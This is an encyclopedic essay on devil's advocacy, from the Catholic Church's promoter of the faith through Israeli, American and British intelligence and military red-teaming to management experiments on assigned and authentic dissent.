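# Devil's advocacy: from the canonization office to red-teaming

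## The promoter of the faith in canonization

Devil's advocacy is the practice of assigning someone to argue against a proposal, whatever that person believes about it. Authentic dissent is disagreement from someone who holds the dissenting view. A red team, a term best known from the armed forces, is a group an organisation assigns to challenge its plans and assumptions or to act as its adversary.

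The phrase "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church. Before the Church declares a dead person a saint, which is called canonization, officials examine the person's life and the miracles that believers credit to his or her intercession. For several centuries, one of those officials, the promoter of the faith (*promotor fidei*), had the job of raising objections. People nicknamed him the "devil's advocate", though this was never his official title, and called the man who argued for the candidate "God's advocate". Managers, intelligence analysts, military planners and people who argue about the risks of AI have since taken up the idea.

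### How the office worked

A case for sainthood, called a cause, starts with supporters, who act through a postulator. The postulator gathers and presents the evidence of holiness or martyrdom. From the later 17th century, a trained advocate argued the cause for them in Rome. Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, a doctoral thesis in canon law, reconstructs the exchange that followed. The promoter studied the file and wrote objections, which canon lawyers called animadversions, and the advocate had to answer them in writing. Cardinals considered both and advised the pope, who alone decided.

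Canon lawyers call this arrangement a *contradictorium*: two opposed parties argue before a separate judge. It follows an old maxim that a judgment takes three people, one to claim, one to answer and one to decide. Around 1200, Pope Innocent III strained this principle by letting church judges open criminal inquiries without an accuser, on the strength of a suspect's bad reputation. Public outcry was supposed to take the place of the accuser, but the judge had to write up the charge himself, and people suspected that he would then lean towards a conviction. Church courts eventually handed the accusation to a prosecutor, the *promotor fiscalis*, from whom the promoter of the faith descends. Good objections were useful, but the prosecutor existed mainly so that the judge would not have to come up with them himself.

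Gray defends the arrangement on the same ground. Without two opposed parties, each bishop or cardinal who studied a cause had to argue both sides himself, and someone who has begun to form an opinion tends to discount the evidence against it. A judge who hears two other people argue only has to decide between them. Gray bases this on common human experience, not measurement, though psychologists could test it.

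Four features of the procedure give later versions something to measure up to:

- The critic held his role by appointment. Under the Code of Canon Law of 1917 he could not praise any part of a cause, and he could never vote for one.
- His objections went on record, in writing.
- The candidate's side had a duty to answer them.
- Someone else judged.

The promoter also had a good deal of leverage. According to Burtsell's (1907) Catholic Encyclopedia entry, *Advocatus Diaboli*, no important act in a cause was valid unless the promoter or his deputy was present.

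### The usual date, and a better one

Pope Sixtus V appears to have founded the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican department that handled causes, in 1588. Gray dates his constitution, *Immensa aeterni Dei*, to 22 January 1588, and so does John Paul II in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, the 1983 constitution that now governs causes. Reference works tend to start the promoter's history in 1587, the year Burtsell gives for the founding. Their link between the founding and the promoter is a bigger problem than the date, because Sixtus provided for five cardinals and mentioned no other officials of the new department, and Gray finds no promoter of the faith anywhere in Sixtus's text.

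The role developed gradually, both before and after that date. When the Council of Basel discussed the cause of Peter of Luxemburg in 1436, some of the council fathers had doubts, and there was a call to hear from a "procurator of the faith" before they concluded. In 1519 Leo X wrote to the bishop of Cremona about the cause of Lorenzo Giustiniani, ordering him to summon the promoter of the faith when witnesses gave evidence. Burtsell treats this as the first formal mention of the office. By 1567 the practice was common enough for judges of the Rota, a papal court, to remark on it. They pointed out that no law required a promoter, and they disliked having the same man prosecute criminals and examine candidates for sainthood.

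The promoter's role was still informal in 1610, when Charles Borromeo, a former archbishop of Milan, was canonized. The *promotor fiscalis*, Giovanni Battista Spada, declared that he had nothing to say against the arguments in Borromeo's favour. Gray takes this as proof that the promoter had no duty to invent objections or press trivial ones. Burtsell describes a stricter role, in which the promoter had to write out every possible argument, "even at times seemingly slight".

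The two accounts may describe different periods. Spada spoke twenty years before objections had to be in writing. An order of 19 January 1630, under Urban VIII, required the promoter to write down the difficulties in any cause so that the cardinals could discuss causes better, and a decree of 1642 repeated it. A promoter who must write something about every cause will find it harder to report that he has no objections. Borromeo's case therefore settles the matter for 1610 but is weaker evidence about later promoters, although Gray holds that raising objections without merit was never part of the job.

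The promoter's post required him to look for problems with a candidate's case, which makes him a devil's advocate in the sense defined above. But he was also supposed to serve the truth, and when he found a real flaw he presumably believed in it. His dissent was therefore partly assigned and partly sincere. The distinction matters because the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that role-played dissent does less for a group's thinking than sincere dissent.

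In January 1631 Urban VIII made Antonio Cerri the first permanent promoter. Until then popes had usually given the task to the *promotor fiscalis*, one cause at a time. Cerri's letter of appointment listed his powers. He could attend any meeting on any cause, including those before the pope, and object there in writing or aloud, on the law or on the facts. He drafted the questions for witnesses, who answered under oath. He could read the candidate's writings, visit the burial place and name deputies to do the same work in distant dioceses. Much of this happened well before any debate, so the promoter helped decide what evidence was gathered as well as how it was interpreted. A decree that May required the promoter and the cardinal in charge of a cause to settle beforehand which points to argue in front of the pope. This kept the discussion away from matters on which everyone already agreed.

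Prospero Lambertini is the best-known holder of the post. His appointment as deputy promoter in 1708 began to separate the office from that of the criminal prosecutor, and he served as promoter from 1712 to 1728. His treatise on beatification and canonization, first published in 1734, guided the Congregation of Rites for almost two centuries. He became Pope Benedict XIV in 1740.

A year later he used the same device in annulment cases. He had heard that church judges were annulling marriages too easily, so he created the defender of the bond, who had to argue in every case that the marriage was valid. One historian whom Gray quotes thinks he did this because he had seen the promoter of the faith succeed. If so, this is about the best testimony in favor of the old office, because he had done the job for twenty years, counting his time as deputy, and thought it worth copying, though his is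 still an insider's opinion.

### What changed in 1983

The 1917 code kept Urban VIII's procedure with few changes. By the 1970s many people in the Church found it slow and cumbersome. John Paul II replaced it through a new constitution. He said he did so mainly because bishops had often asked for a simpler procedure and because the department needed to meet the standards of modern historical research.

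- Articles 1 and 2 put the local bishop in charge of gathering evidence.
- Article 5 gives an undersecretary the task of checking that the bishop followed the rules.
- Articles 6 to 9 create a college of relators. A relator studies the causes assigned to him and, with a collaborator from outside the department, writes the *positio*, the dossier on which everyone else relies. One relator specialises in miracles.
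- Article 10 keeps a single "Promotor of the Faith or Prelate Theologian". He chairs the meeting of theologians, votes in it and writes the report on it. He then attends the meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert, without a vote.
- Articles 13 to 15 set the order of steps, from the undersecretary's check through the theologians to the cardinals and bishops, and leave the decision to the pope.

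The table below describes the change in terms of the four features. Its right-hand column also draws on the department's internal regulations of 2000, which Gray discusses.

| Feature | Under the 1917 code | Since 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic appointed by role | The promoter, who could never vote for a cause | No clear holder; the relator reports problems, the promoter judges |
| Objections on record | The promoter's written animadversions | The promoter's note of questions for the theologians, and the theologians' written opinions |
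| Duty to answer | The advocate had to respond | The promoter may ask the postulator for clarifications |
| Separate judge | The pope, on the cardinals' advice | The pope, on the advice of cardinals and bishops |

The vote in article 10 matters most because, as Gray argues, a man who may vote for a cause cannot also be its opponent. The promoter has therefore gone from critic to judge, and no one else has clearly taken over as critic. No one has the specific duty of arguing against the candidate at the theologians' meeting or at the meeting of cardinals and bishops. If the earlier opinions were all favourable, the cardinals and bishops may see no contrary argument.

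The relator comes closest to replacing the promoter. He must tell the department about any important problem. But he is also responsible for the whole dossier, and the canonist Veraja, whom Gray quotes, thinks he should stay neutral on the candidate's merits. The outside collaborator, whom the postulator proposes, has to swear not to hide any gap or difficulty. The oath is a sensible precaution, but part of the critic's work still falls to someone who probably wants the cause to succeed.

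Even so, John Paul II kept the office. Article 10 names the post, and popes still fill it. In January 2023, Francis appointed Alberto Royo Mejía, a Spanish canon lawyer, under both the old title and the new one (Holy See Press Office, *Resignations and Appointments (continued)*, 2023). Barro and McCleary are therefore wrong to write, in *Protestant Competition is Good for Saints*, that John Paul II "eliminated" the devil's advocate, as many others have also claimed.

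Some accounts err in the other direction. Exaudi (2026) likens the postulator and the promoter to the defence and the prosecution, as though nothing had changed. Royo Mejía also compared the role to a prosecutor's in an interview, Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day ‘devil’s advocate’ in the process of canonization* (2024). He meant that the promoter has a special duty to search for the truth, since devotion or missing research can make a candidate look better than the facts allow. The comparison may well describe how he approaches the work, but it fits the law before 1983 better, because the promoter now votes with those who judge the cause, which a prosecutor doesn't do.

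In the same interview Royo Mejía defended the reform. Under the old system, he said, causes got stuck in "a very tight funnel" because the promoter alone had to study them all. Relators now sort out the historical material and spot the difficulties first, so a cause is in good order when it reaches him and the theologians. He also credited the reform with bringing in historical and psychological knowledge that the older, more legal process left out.

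Gray accepts much of this. He describes the old law as inflexible and slow, and he doesn't want its detailed formalities back, but he wants it to be clear who opposes a cause. He proposes giving the relator the job of raising objections and letting the postulator or the collaborator defend the cause. The present promoter would become simply the Prelate Theologian, and the relator would take over the title of promoter of the faith for his particular cause.

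The two positions are closer than they appear. Royo Mejía's complaint is about one man's workload, which can be reduced without turning the critic into a judge. In 1981 the Polish bishops suggested dividing the work among several promoters, each a specialist in some aspect of a cause. Article 10 also lets the head of the department name a separate promoter for a single cause if it needs one. The bottleneck is therefore a good reason to have more people do the work, but a much weaker reason to leave the opposing role vacant.

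Neither man gives a count of the causes that promoters' objections stopped, or of the unworthy candidates who have got through since. The Church thought the office valuable enough to strengthen it repeatedly over two centuries, but the legal record can't show how many mistakes the office prevented.

### Did a weaker promoter mean more saints?

After centuries in which few saints were named, the number rose sharply around the time the promoter lost his old role. The timing could suggest that he had been holding the numbers down, but it doesn't prove it.

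Beatification, the declaration of a person as "blessed" that normally comes before canonization, clearly became more frequent under John Paul II. Leaving martyrs aside, McCleary and Barro (2022), in *Martyrs and Confessors*, count about 0.7 beatifications a year up to 1977, about 12 a year under both John Paul II and Benedict XVI, and about 10 a year under Francis.

Part of the contrast comes from using an average over nearly four centuries as the baseline, which hides a rise that began before John Paul II. In Barro and McCleary's list of popes, Paul VI beatified 33 non-martyrs in about fifteen years, or 2.2 a year, while the promoter still had the duty to object. John Paul II's rate was seventeen times the long-run average but between five and six times Paul VI's, which is still a large jump.

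The figure of 12 a year covers John Paul II's whole reign, which began in 1978, more than four years before the new constitution, so it can't show whether the rate changed when the promoter's role did.

Other rules changed too. The waiting period before a cause could begin fell from 50 years after death to 5, and the number of miracles required at each stage fell from two to one. McCleary and Barro single out these two changes as having helped increase the numbers. Either could have cleared a backlog of candidates even with a fierce promoter in office.

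Another factor is the pope himself. After allowing for differences such as each region's Catholic population and the length of each reign, Barro and McCleary found that John Paul II beatified seven times as many people as earlier popes, and Benedict XVI four times as many. Benedict worked entirely under the 1983 rules and John Paul II for most of his reign, so the rules are unlikely to explain much of the difference between them. Barro and McCleary think popes also use new saints to keep believers where Protestant churches compete with the Catholic one, an effect that raised beatifications by as much as half in some cases.

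The figures for martyrs are hard to interpret too. Martyrs need no miracle for beatification, so the cut in miracles can't explain why their numbers rose from about 5 a year before 1978 to 40 a year under John Paul II. But 471 of his 1,034 martyrs died in the Spanish Civil War, and Paul VI had ruled that no one should consider those causes until 50 years after the deaths, most of which occurred in 1936. Martyrs also come in large groups, which can make annual totals nearly meaningless. Francis canonized the 813 martyrs of Otranto all at once. Because they made up most of his more than 900 saints, Cardinal Semeraro, then head of the department, laughed when an interviewer mentioned the total and called it "a bit of a joke", Denver Catholic reports.

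The promoter's changed role probably contributed to the rise in beatifications. Royo Mejía says the relators sped causes up, and faster processing means more beatifications a year even if the standard of proof stays the same. A count of successes therefore can't show how much of the rise came from losing a critic and how much from faster processing. The share of causes that failed before and after 1983 would be more informative, but Barro and McCleary's figures cover only the candidates who succeeded.

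## Assigned dissent in intelligence agencies and armed forces

Intelligence agencies tend to appoint a devil's advocate after a disaster. Israel's is the best known, because its army has had one for about fifty years and because the man then in the post warned his superiors shortly before the attack of 7 October 2023.

### Israel's review unit

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had barely begun to call up its reserves. Israeli military intelligence had seen the armies massing, but its senior analysts still believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the concept". The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American research group, calls this a failure of analysis. Israel's intelligence services knew that an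 attack was possible and tried to check whether one was coming, but they understood only when it was too late.

A commission of inquiry led by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, recommended removing several commanders, including Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence. It also thought the government relied too heavily on a single source of assessments, and called for stronger research staffs in the foreign ministry and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service.

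Military intelligence also acquired an internal critic. The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures* traces it to the commission's recommendations. Israelis call the unit the devil's advocate office or *Ipcha Mistabra*, a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". The army calls it "intelligence control". An article in the army's journal, *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), criticizes that name for sounding mechanical and leading people to expect formulaic contrariness and hindsight.

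Kuperwasser (2007), a former head of the research division, describes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* how the office reviewed the division's assessments and wrote papers arguing against them. The office also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Its staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected, and their memos went directly to the head of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers. The army had a separate channel for authentic dissent, the "different opinion" memo, which an analyst who personally disagreed with an assessment could write.

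Like the Church's old promoter of the faith, the Israeli critic had a fixed role and put his objections in writing. But Kuperwasser does not say that the research division had to answer them. The head of military intelligence had to weigh the two sides, but he was also responsible for the assessments that the office attacked, so he was hardly a separate judge. The office has since shrunk to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief.

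### The warnings of September 2023

Before the attack, most Israeli officials believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred and wanted quiet. The head of the review unit challenged this belief four times within a week, according to a Channel 12 report summarised in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He wrote papers on 21 and 26 September that went to decision-makers across the army and the government. He made the same case at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment on the 26th and at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence on the 27th.

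He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, showed signs of recovery.

He was right that Hamas was about to attack, and his warnings reached the right people. But "a confrontation" could have meant a few days of rocket fire, and the reported warnings included no date, place or scale. Commanders could have accepted his argument without expecting thousands of men to cross the border. The published account of the warnings also depends on a letter he wrote that December, after the attack, although two widely circulated papers would be hard to invent.

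Authentic dissent was no more effective. In late September or early October, a sergeant in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, e-mailed senior intelligence officers to warn that Hamas's attack plan was no longer only on paper. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, presents her e-mail alongside a lieutenant colonel's response to her warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant plainly believed what she wrote, and her warning was more specific than the review unit's, but she did not persuade her superiors.

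The unit had little chance to help on the last night. Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026), in *October 7*, list five unusual signs from Gaza, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards, movements by rocket and anti-tank units, and the Hamas military chief's move into an emergency shelter. Ilnai (2026), in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*, reports that at 3:20 a.m. an aide told the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, that all intelligence officials agreed Hamas was in its normal routine. Halevi wrote himself a note: "Do not think this is nothing." He then considered a landing by sea and a raid through a tunnel, but not a mass invasion. None of the five people Ilnai names or describes on the 3:30 call came from the review unit.

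Halevi was in a sense acting as his own devil's advocate. His doubts led to orders for a few reinforcements, which his subordinates did not fully carry out. He and other commanders also wanted to avoid visible moves that might show Hamas how Israel was watching it. The Agranat Commission had criticised Zeira for similarly refusing to switch on special intelligence equipment in Egypt for fear of losing it. Even when a critic persuades people that danger is likely, they may still have reasons like these for doing nothing.

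Later inquiries found that the army had plenty of information but too little internal skepticism. According to the Center for Israel Education, the army's investigation of February 2025 listed a lack of critical internal review among its findings. Goldenberg's *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7 and says it underestimated Hamas* reports that the investigators also called for a culture of "openness, skepticism, listening, learning" in military intelligence. That November, a panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman surveyed 25 inquiries, interviewed 80 officials and concluded that the existing intelligence "could and should have led to an alert", according to the summary quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. Fabian's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel on Hamas attack* reports that the chief of staff then appointed another panel to examine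 how the army had handled reports of Hamas's plans since 2018.

The finding that the army lacked internal review is probably correct even though it had an office for that purpose, because a few officers can write excellent objections without anybody having to revise an estimate. Sending the papers beyond the army did not help much either. A policy brief from the Hoover Institution describes the mistaken beliefs as common to elected and unelected officials for more than a decade, so the politicians who received the warnings mostly shared the assumption the warnings challenged.

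Israelis also knew the danger in general terms. The National Institute for Public Policy reports that two weeks before the attack, the commander of Unit 8200 wrote to his own people that the error of 1973 could recur. *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) finds contempt for the enemy in both failures, along with groupthink, in which a close-knit group pursues agreement at the expense of testing its options.

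### Team B, which was not devil's advocacy

American analysts had also failed to foresee the 1973 war. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes efforts in the following years to make devil's advocacy a regular part of American intelligence work. The most famous challenge to the analysts in that decade, the Team B exercise of 1976, was not devil's advocacy.

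President Gerald Ford's outside advisers on intelligence thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union and pressed for a second opinion. George H. W. Bush, then director of central intelligence, approved one. Three panels of outsiders studied the same secret material as the government's own analysts. One panel covered missile accuracy, another air defence, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

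Pipes and his colleagues acknowledged in their report that the organisers had picked members known to take a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The members largely believed their case, and several, including Pipes and the former Pentagon official Paul Nitze, argued it in public for years afterwards. Team B was therefore a competing analysis by sincere dissenters whom the government had invited, not devil's advocacy.

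They knew the subject and believed what they argued. Their main complaint, that American analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war much as Americans did, was serious. But no fourth panel argued that the CIA was making the Soviet Union look too strong, so all the invited dissent pushed toward a higher estimate of Soviet strength. As an example of the result, Anne Cahn's *Team B* (1993) reports that the team expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had 235.

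A 2005 presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction seems to have had this risk in mind. It wanted contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome", but said they should not simply take a harder line.

The US Army later taught a milder version of the exercise. In the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook* (2012), each team presents its best case and rebuts the other's before an independent jury of peers. The instructors suggest assigning some analysts to the side they don't normally support, which makes those analysts devil's advocates and brings the method much closer to the canon lawyers' *contradictorium*.

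### The CIA's procedure, and attempts to test it

*A Tradecraft Primer*, a US government manual that the CIA released in 2009, teaches analysts a dozen "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step methods meant to expose weak reasoning. Devil's advocacy is one of them. The advocate should:

1. Set out the main judgement, its key assumptions and the evidence for it.
2. Pick the assumptions that look easiest to challenge, including unstated ones.
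3. Check the information for doubtful items, gaps and signs of deception.
4. Bring out the evidence that supports another explanation or contradicts the accepted one.
5. Present any serious flaws to the group.
6. Consider writing a separate contrary paper if the flaws are major.
7. Label the work as devil's advocacy, so that nobody mistakes it for the official view.

The last step protects readers from confusion, but it also makes the paper easy to discount. Under the manual, an analyst with real doubts can volunteer for the role, or a manager can assign it to someone who has none, so readers can't tell from the label which kind of critic wrote the paper. The manual also describes the assigned version partly as a way to reaffirm confidence in the group's judgement, and a manager who wants that reassurance may not choose the toughest critic.

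There is little direct evidence on whether techniques like this improve intelligence. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in the RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that the agencies did not evaluate the techniques systematically. In a small pilot, they found that publications that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications than publications that didn't.

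It is reasonable to want a devil's advocate to broaden the range of outcomes considered, but a broader range doesn't ensure accuracy. An analyst can list six outcomes and still put too much weight on the wrong one. The RAND pilot also couldn't separate a technique's effect from the choice to use it, because analysts may pick these methods for open-ended subjects, or careful analysts may prefer them. The RAND researchers called for controlled experiments and for studies linking the techniques to measures of quality.

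Chang, Berdini, Mandel and colleagues argued in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018) that a method meant to correct one error can push people into the opposite one, for instance from too much confidence into too little. Devil's advocacy carries this risk because it challenges the group's view whether or not that view is correct.

### What the military handbooks teach

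The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, began teaching red-teaming to American officers in 2005. Its handbooks define devil's advocacy, in nearly the same words as the CIA's manual, as building the best possible case against a strongly held view. But their procedure is simpler. The critic takes a stated belief and sets out to prove its opposite, first by reviewing the evidence the staff already had and then by looking for new evidence. The critic then checks the original belief for faulty, overlooked or missing reasons and for hidden assumptions.

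Suppose a staff plans to send three water trucks along the river road to a flooded town, and writes that they will arrive by noon. The critic has to show that the trucks won't arrive by then.

- **Existing evidence.** The staff relied on a motorcyclist who got through on Sunday. The same file has a forecast of heavy rain for Monday night, which nobody used.
- **New evidence.** The critic telephones the road engineer and learns that a bridge on the route can bear ten tonnes. A full truck weighs fourteen.
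- **The original reasoning.** The motorcyclist's trip showed only that a motorcycle could pass. The staff also assumed, without writing it down, that the trucks could unload as soon as they arrived.

The staff can halve the loads or take the hill road. The critic needn't believe the plan will fail, because anyone can check the bridge's weight limit. The Israeli officer's claim about what Hamas intended was harder to check, so his readers had more reason to wonder whether he believed it or was only arguing it because that was his job.

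The procedure hardly changes between versions 6, 7 and 9 of the handbook, but its presentation does. Version 6, of April 2012, includes the story of the Catholic office, credits the method to Morgan Jones's book *The Thinker's Toolkit* and uses government funding of abortion as its example. Version 7, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Teaming Handbook* of about 2015, drops the church story and switches the example to federal funding of private schools. Version 9, the university's *Red Team Handbook* of about 2018, keeps the new example, credits the intelligence writers Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson instead of Jones, and lists the method under both critical thinking and groupthink.

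None of the three versions of the procedure specifies who should play the critic or requires the planners to reply. Elsewhere, in version 7, the instructors told students that a red team needs "top cover", meaning a leader who protects it, and that it cannot work under a dictatorial one. They also warned against staffing a red team with people the organisation "can afford to give up". The school appears to have closed in 2021, though its handbooks are still in circulation.

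The British guides changed more. The UK Ministry of Defence first published its *Red Teaming Handbook* (2010) in February of that year, according to the handbook's official page, and a second edition followed in January 2013. Both concentrated on independent red teams that advise a decision-maker. The third edition, *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), moves away from such teams and towards a "red team mindset", in which people use quick critical techniques on their own everyday work. The ministry's reason is that separate teams take time and staff to set up, and events often move faster than the teams can.

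People who review their own work have a stake in the plan. The ministry still values reviewers who have none, and lists this first among the advantages of an outside team. Part 3 of the handbook therefore keeps formal red teams for complex problems.

Devil's advocacy belongs to the mindset part, as a remedy for overconfidence. Once a plan is ready, the advocate argues that it will fail and explains why. Planners can do this to their own plan, but the ministry expects that to take "some tricky mental gymnastics" and prefers a colleague who had little to do with writing it. The role should rotate. In its advice on groupthink the ministry goes further and calls an external devil's advocate "better still". (It names this advice "mindguarding", which is unfortunate, because the psychologist Irving Janis used "mindguards" for members who shield a group from dissent.)

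| | CIA manual, 2009 | US Army handbook, version 9 | UK handbook, third edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A settled judgement on a critical question | A strong view that people may have formed too early | A finished plan |
| Critic's task | Attack weak assumptions and evidence | Prove the opposite | Argue that the plan will fail, and why |
| Choice of critic | A doubter who volunteers, or a manager's appointee | No rule | Preferably someone little involved, in rotation |
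| Duty to answer | None | None | None, though planners should take the challenge seriously |

The UK Ministry of Defence also recognises that devil's advocacy can do harm. If people pay only "lip service" to the advocate, they overlook his good points, and the planners may grow more confident because their plan has apparently passed a test. The ministry's remedy is to take the challenge seriously, which is sensible but hard to enforce.

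### Critics who become a formality

Micah Zenko, an American political scientist, studied the practice more widely for his book *Red Team* (2015). He interviewed about two hundred people in the armed forces, intelligence, government and business, and drew six conditions for success from their accounts. The boss must want the exercise and support it. The team should be independent but know the organisation well. Its members should be sceptical and tactful, and should know many methods, since people learn to anticipate a familiar one. The boss must be willing to hear bad news and act on it. The organisation should do enough red-teaming to catch problems, but not so much that it wears everyone out.

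At least two of Zenko's six best practices for red teaming concern the leader. Zenko doubts that it helps much when a leader just tells a colleague to play devil's advocate, because the colleague usually shares the background and blind spots of everyone else in the room.

Even a determined critic can end up with no real influence. Zenko describes Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American war game in which the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, and he gave up his command in protest.

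George Ball opposed the Vietnam War from inside Lyndon Johnson's administration. James Thomson, who also worked there, wrote in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that Ball's colleagues treated him as the house devil's advocate and regularly invited him to speak his piece. Ball could feel that he had stood up for what was right, his colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, and the war continued. The label let them treat his sincere dissent as a performance.

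### Judging the critic by the outcome

Most of this evidence comes from cases that became famous because of how they ended. Zenko's book describes two. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan on weak evidence that it was linked to chemical weapons, and no red team had reviewed the intelligence. In 2011 a red team did review the intelligence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, and the raid succeeded. But the red team was more doubtful than the CIA's main analysts, and one member put the chance that he was there as low as 40 percent. Bin Laden was there, so the review can't be credited with finding the right answer, though it may have helped President Obama understand the risk he was taking.

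Failures also can't show whether an assigned critic makes a difference, because nobody can rerun a decision with the critic added or taken away. The British ministry sees a "strong argument" that red-teaming could have improved the analysis before the Iraq War. It may be right, but the Israeli government had a devil's advocate in 2023 and his papers didn't change its mind.

The Israeli unit's record is also hard to judge from one correct warning. An office whose job is to contradict the prevailing view will sometimes be right by luck, and reporters have little reason to look up its papers predicting wars that never happened. A full list of the unit's objections over fifty years, with military intelligence's response to each and what happened next, would show how often it was right and how often anyone listened. Neither Kuperwasser nor the reports on the 2023 warnings provide one.

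## Experiments on role-played and authentic dissent

Experimenters can give some groups a critic and others none, then compare the results. The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known reason to expect the critic to help.

### Janis and groupthink

Janis wanted to know how President Kennedy's very able advisers could have approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed 1961 landing of Cuban exiles. In *Groupthink*, a 1971 article he soon expanded into a book, he blamed their wish to agree. He studied that decision and three other American failures: the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis.

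Janis thought that members of a close group under stress keep up one another's confidence. Open disagreement threatens that confidence, so people hold back their doubts or talk themselves out of them. The others take silence for agreement, and each member concludes that a plan with unanimous support must be sound. Janis distinguished this from fear of punishment, because people in a friendly group may feel free to object but have less desire to.

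The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, is one of his examples. Schlesinger sent Kennedy a memorandum against the invasion but asked only a few timid questions in the meetings. Kennedy knew about Schlesinger's objections and did not call on him when polling the others.

Janis suggested nine remedies. One was that at least one member should play devil's advocate whenever the group weighs its options, challenging the majority's case as a good lawyer would. But his first remedy was broader, that the leader should ask every member to act as a critic and should accept criticism of his own views.

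Janis also described how Lyndon Johnson's circle neutralised its critics. Drawing on James Thomson, the former official who wrote about George Ball, he reported that the group "domesticated" doubters by letting them object as long as they kept their doubts inside the group and didn't challenge its basic assumptions. Johnson would greet his aide Bill Moyers with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." An appointed devil's advocate could easily be neutralised in the same way.

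Later tests have mostly failed to support the theory as a whole. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found little evidence for Janis's central claim that cohesion produces groupthink. In some of the experiments, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less. Studies of leadership gave Janis more support, finding that groups whose leaders pushed a preferred solution generally considered fewer options and used less of their information.

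Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, criticizes groupthink theory more harshly. He cites an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held up, and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction.

A devil's advocate might help even if Janis was wrong about cohesion. But if the main problem is that the leader announces the answer too early, the obvious remedy is for the leader to wait, which Janis also recommended. Having that leader appoint a critic is probably second best.

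### Structured conflict against consensus

Management researchers came to study assigned critics in a different way. In 1969 Richard Mason published a study of dialectical inquiry, in which one side presents a plan, another presents a full counter-plan based on opposite assumptions, and the group debates both. In devil's advocacy, critics only have to attack the plan, not offer their own.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary discussion in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). MBA students worked in groups of four on a written business case. The consensus groups talked until they found a solution everyone could accept. The other groups split into pairs, and one pair wrote down its recommendations and the assumptions behind them.

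- **Devil's advocacy.** The second pair criticised the plan, and the first pair revised it until both could accept it.
- **Dialectical inquiry.** The second pair wrote a rival plan on contrary assumptions. The pairs then debated until they agreed on a set of assumptions and on recommendations that followed from it.

Judges rated the quality of each group's assumptions and recommendations. Groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy scored higher than consensus groups on both measures. Dialectical inquiry groups also scored higher than devil's advocacy groups on assumptions, but not on recommendations.

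But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more accepting of their group's decision and more eager to keep working together. This is a drawback of the other methods, because the people who make a plan often have to carry it out, and a manager may quietly drop a method that staff dislike.

To test whether the conflict groups simply had better members, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with what its members could do alone. Groups that used either conflict method produced significantly better assumptions and recommendations than their average member, and they made better use of their members' abilities than the consensus groups did.

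The advantage also does not seem to depend on using students. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989), Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner ran the three-way comparison with fast-rising middle managers, and the conflict methods again did better than consensus.

In these experiments, the planners had to address the criticism before the group could finish. The military and intelligence handbooks that recommend devil's advocacy do not require this, so an officer who files a contrary paper and hears nothing back is using a weaker method than the one that did well in the laboratory.

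In a 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy did better than an "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive advice without any organised criticism. His results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than individuals who were not. Someone reading a critique alone doesn't have to contradict a colleague or protect a friendship, so this part of the evidence applies less to meetings.

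It remains unclear which of the two conflict methods is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced the better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but took longer.

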